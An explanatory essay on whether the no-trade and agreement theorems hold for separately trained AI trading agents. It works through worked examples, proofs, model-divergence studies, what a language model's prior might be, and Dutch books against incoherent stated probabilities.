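# Does the no-trade theorem hold for separately trained AI systems, and what follows for debate and bargaining between them?

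## Priors, common knowledge and separately trained models

The no-trade theorem is a result in economics about when rational parties should turn down a bet. Suppose two AI agents from different developers are offered a bet against each other on whether a carmaker will ship a million cars this quarter. One thinks it likely, the other thinks it unlikely, and each expects to make money at the price offered. But each agent's acceptance may be a warning to the other, because it may have seen a report that the other has not. Milgrom and Stokey proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that agents who interpret evidence the same way, and who have no other reason to trade, will not trade merely because they have received different private information. The usual way to ensure that agents interpret evidence the same way is to assume that they started from the same probabilities, but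 models from separate training runs may not have done so.

The question is now practical. The US brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced in May that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) that by late September customers had opened more than 150,000 such accounts, and Robinhood was offering everyone else a ready-made agent with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Grigera Naón reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026) that a rival brokerage, Public, lets agents trade event contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. An event contract pays out if a stated event happens, so trading one is betting. Public's software turns the customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer approves before they run, so any caution about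 who is on the other side of a trade has to be in the rules from the start.

### A small example

Suppose the world has four possible states, numbered 1 to 4, and a contract pays $1 if the state is 1 or 4, which we call event E. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it receives the information in question. Agents A and B have the same prior, 1/4 for each state, so both initially give E a probability of 1/2.

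A then learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. An agent's *information partition* divides the states into cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Its probabilities after learning this are its *posterior*.

| State | Does E hold? | A's cell | A's posterior for E | B's cell | B's posterior for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
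| 1 | yes | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

Suppose the true state is 1 and someone proposes that B sell the contract to A for 40 cents. A values it at 50 cents and B at about 33, so going by those values alone, both should accept.

They should not trade. In state 4, B knows that the contract will pay and would never sell it at that price. So if A had seen {3, 4} and found B willing to sell, the state would have to be 3 and the contract would be worthless. A therefore refuses after seeing {3, 4} and buys, if at all, only after seeing {1, 2}. B can work this out, and so learns from A's willingness to buy that the state is not 3. That raises B's probability for E from 1/3 to 1/2, so selling for 40 cents would lose B 10 cents on average, and B declines. *Information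 Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models carry a chain of inference that far by giving them private signals and having them trade.

The partitions in this example, but not the contract, come from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976), which uses them to show that two people can know each other's posteriors and still differ. In state 1, A knows that B's posterior is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in both of the states that A considers possible. B likewise knows that A's posterior is 1/2. But B does not know that A knows B's posterior. B cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 A could not rule out state 4, where B's posterior would be 1.

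The two agents lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Making a fact common knowledge can matter even when everyone already knows it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, that fact is common knowledge.

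Common knowledge can be computed mechanically from the partitions. The procedure starts with the true state and adds every state that A or B cannot tell apart from it. It then repeats this for each added state until no new ones appear. The resulting set is a cell of the *meet* of the two partitions, and an event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the whole set. In the example, the procedure starts at state 1 and reaches all four states, so only what holds in all four is common knowledge. This includes A's posterior of 1/2 but not B's posterior of 1/3.

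A and B can reach agreement by honestly announcing their probabilities, without telling each other what they saw. If B announces 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that the state is not 4. If the state were 3, A would now know it and would announce 0. A instead announces 1/2, which also rules out state 3, so B moves to 1/2 and the two agree after one announcement each.

Two more terms concern reasons to trade that have nothing to do with belief. A *risk-averse* agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. An allocation (who gets what in each state) is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Suppose A and B are both risk-averse, each holds $10 in every state, and neither has learned anything yet. At 50 cents, neither gains on average from trading the contract, and both take on risk. At any other price, one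 of them loses on average. Any bet would therefore leave at least one of them worse off, so $10 each is Pareto-optimal. If instead A held $20 in states 1 and 4 and nothing in the others, and B held the reverse, both would gladly swap half of what they had as insurance, even with no difference of opinion. Milgrom and Stokey exclude this motive by starting from a Pareto-optimal allocation, where the agents have already made all such swaps.

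### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree": if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the agents have seen quite different evidence. This result is now known as the agreement theorem.

The proof is short. Let $p$ be the common prior and let $M$ be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the two posteriors for E. By construction $M$ consists of whole cells of A's partition, $C_1, \dots, C_k$, which do not overlap. Since A's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value $q_A$ in every one of them, which means that

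$$p(E \cap C_j) = q_A \, p(C_j) \quad \text{for each } j.$$

Adding these up over all the cells gives

$$p(E \cap M) = q_A \, p(M), \quad \text{so} \quad q_A = p(E \mid M).$$

$M$ also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same sum gives $q_B = p(E \mid M)$, and the two posteriors are equal. The probability of E given $M$ is a weighted average of A's posteriors in the cells that make up $M$. Those posteriors are all equal, so each one equals the average. B's posteriors average to the same probability because the weights come from the same prior. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) gives the same argument for any number of agents.

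The argument uses the common prior only where the same $p$ appears in both sums. If the agents have different priors $p_A$ and $p_B$, the argument still gives $q_A = p_A(E \mid M)$ and $q_B = p_B(E \mid M)$, but these need not be equal. In the simplest case, neither agent has private information. Suppose A's prior for E is 0.5, B's is 0.3, and they tell each other so. Both numbers are then common knowledge, and neither agent has a reason to change its own. If a contract that pays one dollar when E occurs is priced at 40 cents, A expects to gain 10 cents by buying it and B expects to gain 10 cents by selling it. The other side's acceptance gives neither agent a reason to reconsider, because it reveals nothing new.

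A common prior also has to cover the evidence each agent might have, as well as the event itself. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where both agents start out treating every bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both settle on 1/2. If each instead tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads and the other gets one, the posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. But now neither agent knows how many tosses the other's number is based on, and each may be inclined to give more weight to its own. The theorem still applies, because it assumes the agents also share a prior about the number of tosses, and further rounds of exchange bring them to agreement. For AI agents, the counterpart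 would be a shared prior about what documents, tools and data each is likely to have had, which is a demanding assumption for agents from competing companies, even if they share a prior about the coin.

When two agents continue to disagree openly, some assumption has failed. Their posteriors may not be common knowledge, their priors may differ, or, as Aumann himself suggested, they may suspect each other of systematic errors in working out their posteriors, even if they respect each other's judgement. An AI agent could likewise attribute another agent's posterior to a flaw in its training rather than to evidence, and so give it little weight. Since before Aumann's paper, economists and philosophers have disputed whether rational agents ought to share a prior.

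### Four degrees of separation

Developers make a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the parameters of a neural network, often many billions of numbers, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well across an enormous body of text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, treat the pretrained model as a probability distribution over strings of text that approximates the distribution the data came from. They point out that if models could fit that distribution perfectly, all of them would converge to the same one. *Post-training* is all later training, on example answers, human ratings or tasks with checkable results, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

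Chance enters through the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In pretraining, the seed sets the initial values of the parameters and the order of the data. Changing either one is enough to produce a slightly different model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares five models trained with both kinds of randomness, five with only the initial values varying and five with only the data order varying. The standard deviation of the final prediction error was 0.0082 with both, 0.0076 with initial values alone and 0.0072 with data order alone.

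"Separately trained" can thus mean several things, but it does not cover two copies of one model. Such copies are about as close as AI systems get to Aumann's setting. They have identical parameters, so whatever serves as a prior in one serves as the prior in the other. They come to differ only through their prompts, the documents and tools they use, and the random sampling of words in their answers.

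The next case is two models trained with the same data, code and settings but different random seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of this kind, bringing the total to ten at each of five model sizes. Accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between two runs ended up at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and weak models presumably guess a good deal, so the figure may overstate disagreement between the models that people now trade with. Fehlauer and colleagues studied runs from the same collection and found that runs of the larger models became more similar again late in training, while runs of the smallest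 never did.

The random seed also matters after pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and the results varied between runs by roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote.

Two models from one developer are further apart. Robinhood's customers can choose between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, both from OpenAI, and a pair like that may differ in size and post-training while sharing much of their data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture. Agreement was also higher between models that were individually accurate. Two strong models from rival companies could therefore make more similar mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company. The degrees of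 separation are best taken as ranking pairs of models by how much their training had in common, which need not match how similar their beliefs are.

Models from different developers, like the two agents with the bet on car shipments, differ the most, because each company chooses its own data, architecture and post-training. They can still share biases. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four developers on the same questions about 300 writing systems. According to the paper, the only important feature the models shared was that they had all learned from the same web. Their answers departed from the true base rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. Writing systems are a narrow subject, and there may be little text about the obscure ones, so the similarity could be weaker on other subjects. A shared bias is also less than the common prior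 that the agreement theorem requires. If neither model has private information, and one puts an event at 70 per cent while the other puts it at 80, both may be biased in the same direction and still be willing to bet at 75.

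## What the no-trade theorem proves and what it assumes

The two models that would bet at 75 disagree about how likely the event is, and neither has private evidence. The no-trade theorem allows this kind of disagreement, provided the agents have already made all the bets they want to make on it. If private information then arrives, the theorem rules out further trade.

Milgrom and Stokey divide each state of the world into two parts, written $(\theta, x)$. The part $\theta$ covers everything that directly affects what the agents own or want. In the bet on car shipments, $\theta$ is whether the carmaker ships a million cars. The part $x$ covers everything else, such as a supplier's order book or a count of cars on dealers' lots, and matters only because it may be evidence about $\theta$. Each agent $i$ has a prior $p_i$ that gives every combination of $\theta$ and $x$ a positive probability.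 A *θ-trade* is a trade whose payments depend on $\theta$ alone, as with an event contract. It is *feasible* if the agents hand out no more than they have in total and nobody ends up with a negative amount of anything.

The theorem has four premises:

- **Risk aversion.** No agent likes gambling for its own sake. Indifference to risk is allowed.
- **A Pareto-optimal start.** Before any information arrives, no feasible θ-trade would make one agent better off, judged by its own prior, without making another worse off, judged by that agent's own prior.
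- **Concordant beliefs.** The agents agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis: $p_1(x \mid \theta) = \dots = p_n(x \mid \theta)$ for all $x$ and $\theta$.
- **Common knowledge.** Once the agents have their private information, it is common knowledge that the proposed θ-trade is feasible and that every agent likes it at least as much as not trading.

If all four hold, every agent is indifferent between trading and not trading. If the agents are also strictly risk-averse, the only trade that meets the conditions is one in which nothing changes hands. Milgrom and Stokey mention that Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would accept him.

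### The proof

Suppose some trade $t$ meets the conditions and one agent, $j$, strictly prefers it to not trading. The proof turns $t$ into a trade that the agents should have made before any information arrived.

Let $M$ be the cell of the meet that contains the true state, as in the proof of the agreement theorem. Since it is common knowledge that everyone accepts $t$, each agent would accept it in every one of its own cells inside $M$, and not just in the cell it actually sees:

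$$E_i[U_i(\theta, e_i + t_i) \mid P_i(\omega)] \;\ge\; E_i[U_i(\theta, e_i) \mid P_i(\omega)] \quad \text{for every } \omega \in M.$$

Here $e_i$ is what agent $i$ owns, $U_i$ is its utility, and $P_i(\omega)$ is what it knows at the time of trading, including anything it has inferred from the other agents' behaviour.

Averaging over those cells shows that an agent who knew only that the state was in $M$ would also accept $t$. Before any information arrived, the agents could have agreed to a conditional trade $t^*$, which carries out $t$ if the state is in $M$ and does nothing otherwise. Every agent would therefore have liked $t^*$ at least as much as not trading, and $j$ would have strictly preferred it.

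This is not yet a contradiction, because $t^*$ depends on $x$ and the starting allocation is only optimal relative to θ-trades. The last step replaces $t^*$ with its average for each value of $\theta$:

$$t^{**}_i(\theta) = t_i(\theta)\, p(M \mid \theta).$$

Suppose $t$ has A pay B $10 when the cars ship, and $M$ has a probability of 0.3 given that they ship. Then, when they ship, B has a 30 per cent chance of receiving $10 under $t^*$ and receives $3 for certain under $t^{**}$. Risk-averse agents like the certain payment at least as well. So $t^{**}$ is a feasible θ-trade that makes $j$ better off and nobody worse off, which contradicts the premise that the starting allocation was Pareto-optimal.

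If the agents are strictly risk-averse, $t$ can't be a real trade at all. If it were, and everyone were indifferent, half of $t^{**}$ would make the agents involved strictly better off, because a strictly risk-averse agent prefers the midpoint between two options it likes equally to either one. That again contradicts the premise.

The proof uses concordance only in the formula for $t^{**}$, where $p(M \mid \theta)$ has no subscript because all the agents agree on it. If A put that probability at 0.3 and B put it at 0.5, A's average payment would be $3 while B expected $5, so the trade would not balance. The proof never compares one agent's probability for $\theta$ with another's.

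### A bet over five signals

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the common-knowledge premise with two agents who have the same prior. The hypothesis $\theta$ is 1 or 2, and the signal $x$ runs from 1 to 5.

| $x$ | Prior, θ = 1 | Prior, θ = 2 | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's posterior for θ = 1 | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's posterior for θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {1} | 1/5 |
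| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | 1/5 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |

Under the proposed bet, agent 2 pays agent 1 a dollar if θ = 1, and agent 1 pays agent 2 a dollar if θ = 2. The true signal is $x = 3$, given which the two hypotheses are equally likely.

Naive agents look only at their own posteriors. Agent 1 sees {3, 4} and gives θ = 1 a probability of 2/3. Agent 2 sees {2, 3} and gives θ = 2 a probability of 2/3. Each expects to gain 33 cents, so they bet, although one agent's gain is the other's loss.

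Suppose each agent now reasons one step about what the other's acceptance reveals. Agent 1 knows that $x$ is 3 or 4. If it is 3, agent 2 has a posterior of 2/3 and accepts. If it is 4, agent 2 sees {4, 5}, has a posterior of 5/9, and also accepts. Agent 2's acceptance gives agent 1 no new information, so agent 1 still wants to bet. The table is symmetrical, so agent 2 reasons the same way and they bet again.

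Agents with *rational expectations* follow the reasoning through every step. If $x$ were 1, agent 2 would know it and refuse. So if agent 1 saw {1, 2} and found agent 2 willing, $x$ would have to be 2, where θ = 1 has a probability of only 1/4. Agent 1 therefore refuses on {1, 2}. By the same argument, agent 2 refuses on {4, 5}. Agent 1, who actually sees {3, 4}, can infer that the bet will take effect only if $x$ is 3. At $x = 3$ the odds are even, so the expected gain is zero. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent to the bet. If both agents are even slightly risk-averse, both decline.

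The naive bet is consistent with the theorem because the agents' willingness to make it is not common knowledge. At $x = 3$, each agent knows that the other would naively accept. But agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows agent 1 would accept. As far as agent 1 can tell, $x$ might be 4. Agent 2 could not then rule out $x = 5$, where agent 1 would refuse.

No finite number of levels of "each knows that the other knows" is enough for the theorem in general, as Morris (2009) points out in *Trade and Information*. An approximate version does hold, with some qualifications, if common knowledge is weakened to *common p-belief* with $p$ close to 1. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$, everyone gives a probability of at least $p$ to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. This is a more realistic standard for AI agents, which can hardly be certain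 of how another company's agent reasons, but it still requires infinitely many levels of belief.

### Agreeing on the evidence without agreeing on the hypothesis

Summaries of the theorem usually name a common prior as the condition. Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, for example, describe it as a result about rational agents with common priors. A common prior is sufficient, but it is more than the theorem needs. Any prior over $\theta$ and $x$ splits into two factors,

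$$p_i(\theta, x) = p_i(\theta)\, p_i(x \mid \theta),$$

and a common prior makes both the same for everyone. Concordance concerns only $p_i(x \mid \theta)$. Milgrom and Stokey have in mind statistical problems in which people hold different views about an unknown quantity but the chance of each observation, given that quantity, is an objective matter.

Suppose again that A and B disagree only about the hypotheses, with A giving an event E a prior of 0.5 and B giving it 0.3. Each starts with $10 and has logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion in which an extra dollar matters less the more an agent has. At a price of 40 cents, A wants to buy about 4.17 contracts that pay a dollar if E happens, and B wants to sell exactly that many. After the trade, A has $12.50 if E happens and $8.33 if it does not, while B has $7.50 and $11.67 respectively. They still disagree, but they stop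 betting because another contract would add more risk than either thinks it is worth.

Both agents then receive a report that they consider twice as likely if E is true as if it is false. Their probabilities rise considerably, A's to 0.67 and B's to 0.46, and the gap between them stays about the same. But they have no reason to trade, because the price at which each is content with its existing holdings has risen to 57 cents. If B had instead thought the report uninformative, B would still be content at 40 cents, and A would buy more from B at any price between 40 and 57 cents.

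The market price in this example moves from odds of 2:3 to 4:3, doubling just as each agent's own odds did. Milgrom and Stokey prove more generally that when beliefs are concordant, there is always an equilibrium in which relative prices change in proportion to the agreed likelihood of the evidence. Anyone watching can work out from the price change what the agents' combined evidence implies, without knowing their priors, their wealth or their taste for risk. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledge that the result makes it puzzling why anyone would pay to gather information that they cannot profit from.

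Agents who disagree about a hypothesis and have not yet bet on it will still trade after receiving private information. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis 2025) gives an example in which a security pays either +1 or −1. Agent 1's prior probability of +1 is 1/3, and agent 2's is 2/3. Each then receives a private signal that is uninformative alone, but the two signals together reveal the payoff. It is therefore common knowledge that agent 1 values the security at −1/3 and agent 2 values it at +1/3, and agent 2 buys it. Their beliefs are nevertheless concordant, because each payoff can come with two possible pairs of signals, and both agents consider those pairs equally likely given that payoff. The trade comes entirely from their original disagreement, and they would have wanted it before seeing any signals.

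For AI models, we therefore need to ask both whether they give hypotheses the same probability and whether they interpret evidence the same way. If they differ only about a hypothesis, they can bet on it once and then keep their positions when new private information arrives. If they interpret evidence differently, each new document may lead them to trade again. Even the one-time bets could add up to a good deal of trade, since exchanges keep listing event contracts on new questions.

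The two parts can be hard to separate. Suppose A trusts the supplier's reports and B suspects the supplier of exaggerating, but they agree about what an honest supplier and an exaggerating one would each report. They disagree about a hypothesis, namely whether the supplier is honest. But if no contract pays out on the supplier's honesty, they cannot bet on it separately, and they will disagree about how strongly the report supports a million shipments. Their beliefs about the shipments are then not concordant. Concordance also requires them to agree on how likely each was to come across each piece of evidence, as in Aumann's example of the unknown number of coin tosses.

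When everyone sees the same evidence, a weaker condition will do. Milgrom and Stokey state that if someone announces $x$ publicly, and utility functions are concave and differentiable, there is no further trade exactly when the agents agree on the *ratios* of the likelihoods:

$$\frac{p_1(x \mid \theta)}{p_1(x \mid \theta')} = \dots = \frac{p_n(x \mid \theta)}{p_n(x \mid \theta')} \quad \text{for all } x, \theta, \theta'.$$

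Suppose an analyst will publish either a detailed report, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or a brief one, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A and B agree on this, and that the report's length is unrelated to whether the cars ship. But A thinks the probability of a detailed report is 0.8, and B thinks it is 0.2. If the cars are going to ship, A therefore gives a detailed favourable report a probability of 0.72 and B gives it 0.18, so their beliefs are not concordant. Once they see such a report, though, both consider it nine times as likely if the cars ship as if they do not, so they have no reason to trade.

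If they learn only that the report was favourable, the disagreement does matter. A thinks a favourable report is about five times as likely if the cars ship as if they don't, while B thinks it is only about twice as likely. The other side often learns only part of a trader's private information in this way, since an offer to buy suggests that the buyer saw something encouraging but doesn't reveal what it was.

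Later work asked which conditions on beliefs are both necessary and sufficient to rule out trade. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, found that the answer depends on when the agents can trade. According to Zhang's (2011) summary of the paper, if agents can make deals before their signals arrive, the condition is that their beliefs are concordant. If they trade after the signals arrive, it is enough that their posteriors could have come from concordant beliefs, whatever probability each agent gave beforehand to receiving its own signal.

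Economists now commonly use "common prior" in a similar way, to mean that the agents' posteriors are consistent with some shared prior, whether or not the agents ever held it (Morris 2020, *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*). In this sense, a common prior is also necessary for no trade among risk-neutral agents. If none exists, there is some bet, possibly with payments that depend on the agents' signals, that every agent would be willing to accept and at least one would strictly prefer to not betting. This definition helps with AI models, because it may be hard to identify a time before they had any evidence. In principle, checking for a common prior requires only the posteriors that each model would have after each thing it might have read.

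### What kind of trade returns when a premise fails

Two related results reach the same conclusion for markets. *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982), which builds on *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria* (Kreps, 1977), considers traders who share a prior and draw inferences from the market price. In a market that is purely a bet, the traders' gains add up to zero. No rational trader who is risk-averse or risk-neutral would accept an expected loss, so nobody can expect a gain. Risk-averse traders therefore stay out, and risk-neutral ones may trade but expect no gain from it. Tirole compares this to a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Only a listener with a counterexample in mind would accept, so the speaker should not offer.

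Tirole also lists ways speculation can return, most of which involve dropping a premise of Milgrom and Stokey's theorem. For example, agents gamble if they are not risk-averse. Few people would knowingly build a risk-seeking trading agent, but if a developer rewards an agent only for finishing first in a trading contest, it might have good reason to accept bets that lose money on average.

If the starting allocation is not Pareto-optimal, agents trade to insure themselves or to bet on hypotheses they have not yet bet on. A supplier to the carmaker already loses money when shipments fall short, so its agent might sell the contract for less than it thinks the contract is worth. Such hedging can also make trade based on private information possible, because a buyer who knows that some sellers are only hedging has less reason to treat an offer to sell as bad news.

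Without concordance, agents can bet on how good their evidence is. In an example from Morris's 2009 talk, Alice and Bob both consider two states equally likely. Only Alice receives a signal, which she thinks is correct with probability 3/4 and Bob thinks is correct with probability 2/3. Alice predicts the state. Bob pays her $24 if she is right, and she pays him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain $3 on average, and Bob expects to gain $4. Both accept the bet even though they started with the same beliefs about the states and their views are common knowledge.

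But agents who read evidence differently do not always trade. If Alice instead puts her signal's reliability at 2/3 and Bob puts it at 3/4, the natural bet is reversed, with Alice paying $24 if her prediction is right and receiving $60 if it is wrong. Both would expect to gain if she predicted honestly. But Alice would do much better by deliberately predicting the wrong state, and Bob, knowing this, would refuse. So when only one agent can see the signal, a bet is possible if that agent is overconfident in it, but not if the agent is underconfident. An AI agent that overrates its own private research would be in the same position as Alice in the first example.

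Tirole's list also includes traders who are not rational, or who buy or sell a fixed amount whatever the price. The rational traders as a group can then expect to profit at their expense. Software that follows fixed rules, as Public's does, could lose money this way.

The theorem also assumes that agents update by Bayes' rule on information that rules out some states. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) considers broader kinds of information, such as a statement about how probable an event is. In its example, two traders have the same utility function and 5 units of a good in each of three states. Public information of this broader kind leads them to disagree, and both then prefer a trade that gives one of them 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the others. AI agents read many forecasts and opinions, so this may matter in practice.

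An agent may also trade to learn about itself. *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem* (Lubensky and Smith, 2014) models fully rational traders with a common prior who trade on private information because they learn from the results how skilled they are. Those who discover they have little skill leave the market. Similarly, a customer might give a new AI agent a small account to see how well it trades.

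Li and Deng argue that limits on computation can produce trade even between AI agents with a common prior. In their model, each agent commits to a repeating cycle of moves in a game, and more computing power means a longer cycle. Agents can always approach an equilibrium as the cycles grow if their cycles differ slightly in length, but sometimes cannot if the lengths are equal, because each agent can then fit its moves exactly to the other's. Li and Deng count the absence of an equilibrium as trade, but their agents never decide whether to accept a bet, so the result does not show that the no-trade theorem fails for agents with limited computing power.

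Without common knowledge, the naive bets of the five-signal example return, though they may not last. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) shows that experience can substitute for common knowledge when risk-averse agents trade repeatedly from an efficient starting point. If the agents have no other reason to trade, at least one of them must be doing worse than it would by staying out. That agent can discover this by comparing its results with what it would have had without trading, and then stop, without reasoning about what the others know. An AI agent with a fixed model and fixed rules will not do this by itself, so the customer would have to notice the losses and change the rules.

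## What a prior could be in a trained model

Milgrom and Stokey assume that each agent has a set of probabilities $p_i$ before any information arrives. Nobody can open a trained model and read its prior. At least four things about a language model could count as $p_i$.

### Four candidates

Even before training, a network's architecture, the initial values of its parameters and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) make it more likely to learn some patterns than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this *inductive bias*. Like a prior, it comes before all the evidence, but it doesn't include beliefs about specific matters such as car shipments, and an untrained language model gives almost every next word about the same probability.

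Pretraining then produces a *predictive distribution* over text. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute the probability it assigns to "yes" following a question about the carmaker. But that probability is about text, which can differ from the world. If newspapers write more about record quarters than about ordinary ones, record quarters will be overrepresented in print.

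After post-training, a model can also give a *stated probability* when asked, and this may differ from the probabilities behind its outputs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the probabilities a model stated for its choices differed from those implied by the choices it made.

The last candidate is the model's *betting odds*, meaning the prices at which it will buy or sell a contract. The no-trade theorem concerns these odds, because its conditions are about which trades are at least as good for each agent as not trading. If a risk-neutral agent states a 70 per cent probability for an event but never pays more than 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, the theorem applies to the 50 per cent figure.

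Whether agents have a common prior, as economists now use the term, depends only on the odds each agent would assign after each thing it might learn. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states, in which agent 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. If the agent starts with a probability of 1/5 for each state, it will treat the states in the set it learns as equally likely. It would have the same posteriors if it had started with 1/6 for each of the first three states and 1/4 for each of the other two, so once it has its information, it would accept exactly the same bets.

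Stated probabilities would be a convenient substitute for betting odds, since anyone can ask for them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how well the two match by presenting the same decision as a probability above which to act, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one third. The decisions concerned kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds the paper plots, started to act at close to the right probability in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet, which could be a form of risk aversion. The stakes were only points, so a model might behave differently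 with a customer's money.

A model's actions can also reveal information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. The probability and decision together predicted the true diagnosis better than the stated probability alone, though only a little better for the strongest models. The stated probability therefore didn't contain all the model's information. So an agent trying to infer what another agent has seen should consider the bets the other accepts as well as the probability it states.

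### Training data as information or as prior

Suppose thousands of articles in a model's training data lead it to give the carmaker a 70 per cent chance of shipping a million cars. We could treat those articles as private information that updated an earlier prior, which the model shared with other models. Or we could treat the 70 per cent as its prior and count only later prompts and documents as information.

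The two readings have opposite implications for betting. If training data count as information, another model's willingness to bet is evidence that it was trained on different data, and the models should defer to each other until they agree. If training instead produces the prior, a disagreement that comes from training gives neither model a reason to change its beliefs, so they can bet on it.

The information reading is most natural for two models trained with the same recipe on different data. Suppose both start out treating every on-time rate for a supplier as equally likely, and each then receives ten delivery records. Nine of model A's deliveries were on time, and seven of model B's. With $s$ on-time deliveries out of $n$, the probability that the next one is on time is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, so A's estimate is 83 per cent and B's is 67 per cent. If no record appears in both sets, 16 of the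 20 deliveries were on time, and both models should move to 77 per cent. If instead the sets share six records, all of on-time deliveries, there are only 14 separate deliveries, ten of them on time, and both models should move to 69 per cent.

So the models need information about how much their training data overlap, as well as each other's probabilities. The overlap is hard to determine if the models cannot list their training data. The example also assumes that training works like Bayes' rule, whereas real training adjusts parameters until the predictions fit the data. If the same training recipe were run on different datasets, the resulting answers might not all be consistent with a single prior.

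If two models are trained on the same data with different random seeds, a difference in information cannot explain why they disagree. The seed carries no information about deliveries, and two Bayesian agents with the same prior and the same data would agree exactly. Yet the PolyPythias runs often gave different answers. Either such models have different priors or they make different errors.

If we count each run's initial parameter values as its prior, the runs have different priors and need not defer to each other. If the prior is instead the training recipe, a run's difference from the average of all runs is noise, so the run should move towards that average. How a rational agent should view its own starting point depends on questions like those in the economist Robin Hanson's argument about the origins of priors.

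Even two copies of one model can give different probabilities by chance. Smolin and Wilder had copies reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the copy had followed. Neither copy had seen evidence the other lacked, but one may have thought of an argument the other missed, so it would make sense for them to compare arguments before betting.

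Most pairs of models probably differ in both information and priors. If only one model was given a court filing, the difference is information. If one has learned to treat company press releases as reliable, that is closer to a difference in priors, and it may not be traceable to any particular document. The practical test is to measure how much a model changes its odds when it is given another model's odds.

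### Sure profits from incoherent probabilities

So far we have assumed that each model has one set of probabilities. A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when no set of bets at those probabilities guarantees a profit. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*.

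*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities to a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. Someone who buys $1 contracts on the two narrow ranges from the model and sells the model a $1 contract on the wide range makes about 3 cents whatever the return is, because the payouts cancel.

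The profit is the same in every state, so the other party would want it whatever its prior or degree of risk aversion. The model's acceptance gives the other party no reason to refuse, because no private information could turn a sure gain into a loss. The no-trade theorem does not apply because no prior $p_i$ fits all of the incoherent model's bets.

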